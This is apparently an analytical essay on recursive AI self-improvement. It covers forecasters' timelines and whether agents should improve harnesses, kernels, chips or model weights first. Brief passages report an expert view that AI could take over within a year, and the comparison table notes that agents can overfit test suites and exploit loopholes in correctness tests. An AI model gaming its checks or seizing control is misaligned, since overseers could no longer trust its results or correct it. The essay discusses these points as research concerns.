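Forecasters have brought their dates forward considerably in a short time. In an August 2025 METR study, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training computation with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. These probabilities now look low, because METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests that the company may already have doubled its pace.

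In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. His estimate does not cover whether such a system would accelerate AI progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecast within three months, but in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. They had begun extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers, because their older method, based on METR's time horizons, required guessing which horizon would amount to full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather keep only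 its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this point would probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave such a speedup by November less than a 4 percent chance.

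They used several methods, and most of the dates fall between July 2027 and mid-2028. One method, which comes close to the condition for acceleration, extrapolates how much each ECI point adds to the speed of AI research. They conclude that this amount must have been rising recently, and the method gives a date of July or December 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

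Others have used the same evidence to forecast rapid progress. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

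Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli considers experimental compute a likely cause. If so, less of the acceleration comes from AI, and the self-improvement loop is weaker than forecasters assume.

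Tadepalli also objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, which METR did not examine. An AI that has mastered AI research may still lack data from other fields, and people who expect slow progress usually do so for reasons like this. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities allows for this possibility, since their condition depends only on abilities useful for AI research. But they add that an AI that became very good at research might also discover methods that help in every field.

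Davidson, who takes METR's findings at face value, is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating once AI has automated the research. Davidson writes that it "could still go either way", but expects full automation to make progress much faster than it is today even without continued acceleration.

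## Whether infrastructure is easier to improve than the model

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration concerns AI development as a whole, so it doesn't settle which target a company should give its agents first. Several writers favour the harness, the software around the model. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, thinks RSI is unlikely to start with models rewriting their own weights, and expects agents to work on the harness first. Schmid calls the harness "the easier target". Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* adds that a team can change, test and roll back a harness much more easily than a model. Cunningham and colleagues predict more generally that AI will help most where checking a change takes few resources, as in faster inference, and less where it takes many, as in new architectures.

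### The argument from quick tests

Together, these views amount to an argument in four steps:

1. A self-improvement loop finds improvements by trying out proposals, and most proposals fail.
2. A change to the infrastructure is quick and cheap to test, a timer or test suite can measure the result exactly, and engineers can undo the change if it does harm.
3. A change to the model may need a long and expensive training run, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the model is better.
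4. With the same time and money, a loop will therefore find many more improvements in the infrastructure.

Test speed matters a great deal. The agent that worked on nanochat found about 20 useful changes among 700, or one in 35. At that rate, a loop would find an improvement about every three hours if each test took five minutes, but only about every eight months if each test took a week.

Tests of a harness can also be very cheap. Schmid describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing power revising one. Kimi K3 solved 79 of 89 terminal tasks with the revised harness, up from 69 with the original. The agent had improved how the harness retried failed steps, detected loops and handled running processes.

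The table compares the targets. It leaves out gains on code that was slow to begin with, such as Anthropic's 52-fold speedup.

| Target | Time per test | Cost per test | Verifier | Largest gain | Ceiling | Sign of a better improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hours in design software, over a year in silicon | Up to $650 million for a finished design | Strong for correctness, but speed is an estimate until manufacture | 14% on one block | Physics, memory speed, factories | None due to the chips |
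| Kernels and schedulers | Seconds to hours | Usually very low | Exact timer, correctness tests with loopholes | 60% more requests served, for an advertising model | The chip's peak speed | None measured |
| Harness | Minutes to hours | Low, but rises with the number of test tasks | Test suites, which agents can overfit | From 20% to 50% of coding tasks | What the model can do | Darwin Gödel Machine's control run |
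| Training recipe, small runs | Minutes to hours | A few dollars | Exact loss, uncertain transfer to large models | 18% less training time | Unknown | None, as the trained models are too weak |
| Training recipe, full scale | Weeks to months | Millions of dollars | Loss and benchmarks, with few repeats | Loss falling 7 times as fast, AI's share unknown | Unknown | Indirect, from Anthropic's doubled pace |
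| Weights | Minutes to hours | A few hours on one chip | Exact where answers are known | 6.6 points in mathematics | Quality and variety of feedback | SelfWrite's five rounds, without a control |

Chips, in the first row, don't fit the argument. They are infrastructure, but a company waits longer for a new chip than for a new model and can't undo a mistake once the chip is made. Small training runs don't fit either, because they change the model's recipe yet take only minutes. How easy a target is to improve therefore depends less on whether it is infrastructure or part of the model than on how soon a reliable result comes back. The argument works well for kernels, schedulers and harnesses, and it also applies to much small-scale model research.

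The argument gives a good reason to expect progress on these targets first. But it doesn't establish that self-improvement will go furthest there, because many small improvements can matter less than one large one.

### One fast component and one slow one

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple model to show how rapid progress on one part can fail to carry over to the whole. Overall efficiency *A* depends on two algorithms with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. AI improves only the second. If training needs both and their computing costs add up, then

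1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

The table keeps *A*₁ at 1 and raises *A*₂. The last column gives the effect of improving *A*₂ by a further 1 percent.

| *A*₂ | Overall efficiency *A* | Effect of a further 1% on *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

A tenfold gain in *A*₂ raises overall efficiency from 0.5 to 0.91, and no gain can raise it above 1. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a feedback loop. At first, each improvement in *A*₂ makes the AI noticeably better at finding the next one. Later, the AI may still improve *A*₂ quickly, but overall efficiency barely rises. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also starts to speed up work on the slow component.

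The model fits kernels well, because a faster matrix multiplication leaves the rest of the training run unchanged. It fits the relation between infrastructure and the AI model less well. If every kernel ran twice as fast, any training recipe would finish in half the time, and a recipe that was twice as efficient would halve the time again. These two gains multiply, so faster kernels are still useful when progress on the recipe is slow.

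The more serious limit is that infrastructure has little room to improve. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a kernel that runs at 50 percent efficiency can at most become twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, better training methods bring a doubling about every seven and a half months.

*Levels of AI Self-Improvement* argues that an AI could become very capable by combining small optimisations on many levels, such as its hardware, its code and what it learns, even though each level has diminishing returns. The arithmetic partly supports this. If improving each of five independent targets doubled performance, the combined gain would be 32-fold, equal to about three years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year.

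The actual gains so far are much smaller than 32-fold, though still a large saving for a company. OpenAI's kernels let it serve 25 percent more tokens for the same money, its draft model made generation 15 percent more efficient, and its chip does about 1.7 times as much work per watt. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 2.4, but AI was responsible for only part of the chip's advantage, and a new chip needs new kernels.

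### The ceiling of a frozen model

Harness improvements have a different kind of limit. Gradient Flow points out that better prompts and workflows help a model use the abilities it has but can't give it abilities it lacks. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, express this as a limit on the sum of all gains. If an agent's work starts at a quality of 0.6 and no harness can raise it above 0.9 with the same model, the gains can't total more than 0.3. If each round adds at least 0.01, improvement must end within 30 rounds.

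They assume, but don't prove, that every model has such a ceiling. They also don't expect progress toward it to be steady. For example, if an agent writes a script that runs tests in isolation, it can check patches that it couldn't check before, and its progress may speed up again with the same weights. They propose an experiment that would add such tools one at a time to a fixed model, but they haven't run it.

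Older experiments suggest that infrastructure may be easy to improve only for a model that is already good enough. Weng describes the Self-Taught Optimizer from 2023, a program that used a language model to improve other programs and then itself. Its average results improved from round to round with GPT-4 but got worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

*Harness Self-Evolution*, a guide to agent design, separates the ability to write good harness updates from the ability to benefit from them. The model that solves the most tasks isn't necessarily the best at improving a harness, so the guide suggests that one model write the updates and another use them. This could help a weak model for a while, but the model's own abilities would still limit how far it could improve.

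*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two levels. Its system gives a task to an open model, gpt-oss-120b. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the logs and decides whether to rewrite the first model's harness or train its weights. In all three tasks, the second model began with the harness and switched to training when progress stalled.

| Task | Start | After harness changes | After training as well |
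|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 charges for Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% correct | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a kernel for a protein-structure model | 1× | 1.14× | 14× |
| Removing noise from single-cell RNA data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training supplied knowledge that no harness could. Their results don't establish this, because training always came second and used additional computing power, and they report no run that spent the same extra effort on the harness. Weng calls the evidence provisional, partly because the baselines are weak and the model giving the feedback is much stronger than the one doing the tasks.

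The kernel from the harness stage was still more than ten times slower than the best earlier one, although the kernel result looks the most impressive. KernelEvolve writes fast kernels without training its models during the search, so the limit here probably comes from gpt-oss-120b rather than from harnesses in general. In the RNA task, the gain from training came from two lines of code that round the results to whole, non-negative numbers. A stronger model might well have written these lines without training.

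On the legal and RNA tasks, harness changes produced most of the gain. It therefore makes sense that SIA started with harness changes, which take fewer resources, and trained the model when they stopped working. This supports the tractability argument, but it also shows why a company wouldn't want to stop at the harness.

### What infrastructure gives back to the model

One argument for improving infrastructure, despite the limits on how far it can be improved, is that doing so frees computing power for work on the model. The cases support this, but the benefit is limited. OpenAI's kernels provided an extra 25 percent, which a company whose computing power grows 3.3-fold a year would have gained anyway in about ten weeks.

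Larger savings are possible in some systems. Gradient Flow cites an experiment in which a better way of passing information between agents cut inference costs by up to 60 percent, which would let a company run two and a half times as many agents for the same money. Such savings are especially valuable if researchers are short of chips for experiments, but each one speeds up research only once.

The next model may also make harness improvements unnecessary. Weng compares this with prompt engineering, where many tricks for wording instructions lost their importance as models got better at following plain ones. Some harness changes similarly seem to compensate for weaknesses in the model. *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses* describes a system called Self-Harness, which stopped an agent from running the same command twice in a row and made it recreate missing files. A better model may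 not need these rules. Weng also notes that Self-Harness wrote different instructions for different models, depending on their weaknesses.

But even the strongest models still benefit from such work. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports an experiment in which six frontier models each revised their own harness without access to their weights. All six improved, by 5.6 to 9.2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 started at 83.4 and 84.5 points, so each closed at least a third of its gap to 100. Their gains should have been near zero if harness changes repaired only the faults of weaker models.

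The same paper compares improvement with and without an update to the improver itself. The gain per round first fell to 1.5 points or less in the fourth round without the update, and in the fifth with it. The updated improver was better, but it delayed the decline by only one round.

An improvement to a harness needn't be lost if the model absorbs the harness. In *BaseRSI* (2026), a model that reads text and images improves its harness and then writes each accepted change into its own weights. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) uses various harnesses to help a weak model solve more tasks, and aims to preserve the useful behaviour after those harnesses are removed. According to Schmid, *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) revises a harness partly to record better work for later models to learn from.

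This is probably the best reason to think that harness work could have lasting effects. A temporary tool can help a model produce examples it couldn't have produced alone, and training on those examples can make the result permanent. So far, the public evidence comes from research systems, and no AI company has shown how much of a frontier model's improvement came from a harness that improved itself.

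A better harness can also help agents do research on models. Weng expects mature harnesses to let agents run more of the research on their successors. AIDE² is a small example, since its final agent was better than its first at training machine-learning models. If Weng is right, self-improvement would start with the harness, but most of the benefit would come from what agents discover about models.

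Recent progress on models is the strongest challenge to the ranking. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, though how much AI contributed is unknown. Claude Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to a human training record, in experiments where each test was short. Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, which Weng thought RSI was unlikely to start with, but its gains didn't build on each other. Kernels and harnesses remain easier to improve, but the model now looks like the more consequential target.

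### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, thinks the whole process will lose efficiency as it grows. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Lambert sees three sources of friction:

- **Narrow goals.** An agent can lower a single loss, but top researchers have to make many ideas work together, and a model with a better score may not be more useful.
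- **Similar agents.** Thousands of copies tend to propose the same solutions, and people can direct only so many of them. Many researchers can manage three or four agents, but few could think of 300 tasks a day.
- **Limited resources.** People will still decide which projects get computing power worth billions of dollars.

The essay calls the underlying problem a "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for how further progress gets harder as researchers understand more about intelligence.

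Some evidence supports the second friction. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 software problems. Most agents failed on 23 of the problems, and on some problems every agent failed. More attempts still help if a checker can recognise a right answer, but voting can't select an answer that most agents miss. The test used two models from a single company and very similar prompts, so a more varied group might do better.

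Evidence for a general slowdown is harder to interpret. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one commit to the next. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may occur whenever a programmer nears the end of a job.

The best objection to Lambert is that friction doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. In Burtsev's terms, it lowers the reproduction number, but not necessarily below 1. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses, but no estimate of their size. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast also fits badly with a nearly linear trend. However, a loop too weak to sustain acceleration could have produced that speedup.

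Lambert also doubts that current methods will lead to fundamentally new ones. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* shares this doubt but notes that sufficiently capable systems might discover new approaches and so escape diminishing returns. It expects a version of this in the coming decade, at first from people working with agents. The essay also cites India's drug industry, which avoided the obstacles of Western drug development by inventing much cheaper ways to make medicines, but took years to do so. An AI company might similarly find a way around a bottleneck but take a long time to do it.

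### Improvement spread over many tools

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler questions the picture of a single AI that improves itself and describes a process spread over many tools and the people who use them. One tool prepares data, another searches for good settings, and others write code or track experiments. Researchers once derived by hand the formulas for adjusting a network's weights. Software such as Theano automated this, which let many more people use neural networks and try more ambitious designs.

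Drexler argues that easing one bottleneck brings only a small change, but removing all of them would bring a revolution. Similarly, in the two-component model, raising *A*₂ tenfold on its own takes overall efficiency from 0.5 to 0.91, while raising both components tenfold takes it to 5. A company that concentrates on the easiest target can therefore miss most of the possible gain.

This view describes AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve well, since neither rewrites the language models it depends on. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because Sol rewrote kernels, ran the training of a draft model and reportedly post-trained a smaller model on its own. When one general model does so many jobs, a better version of it can ease many bottlenecks at once. That is the main objection to Drexler's expectation of gradual accumulation. Drexler could reply that coordinating tools is just another task, so a system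 can be general even if none of its tools is. But this doesn't settle how fast progress can go, since a network of tools could accelerate just as a single system could.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Even if a loop accelerates, it may do so only in certain kinds of work. It needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, so broad ones, such as the ability to run a hospital, may lag behind.

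Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how well algorithmic gains carry over to them. Suppose the loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency grows faster and faster, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency makes the effect of further gains on broad capabilities 0.3 percent weaker. The relevant sum for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Since this is below 1, their growth slows while algorithmic progress speeds up.

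Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics, software and other work that a program can check. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

Choosing targets by how quickly they can be tested also steers the loop toward the tasks that are easiest to check. A harness tuned on coding problems may not help much with other work. Gradient Flow gives the example of a company whose agents close more support tickets without making customers any happier. It expects the first benefit of self-improvement to be cheaper AI rather than smarter AI.

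Faster kernels and better chips have broader effects, since they make it cheaper to train a model on anything. But someone still has to supply the data and judge the results, which can take months in a hospital or a court. The main hope for a faster spread is a general discovery, such as an algorithm described by Cunningham and colleagues that would learn from very few examples and keep updating its weights in use. An agent might find such an algorithm while trying only to raise a benchmark score, and models could then learn much faster from work that no program can grade.
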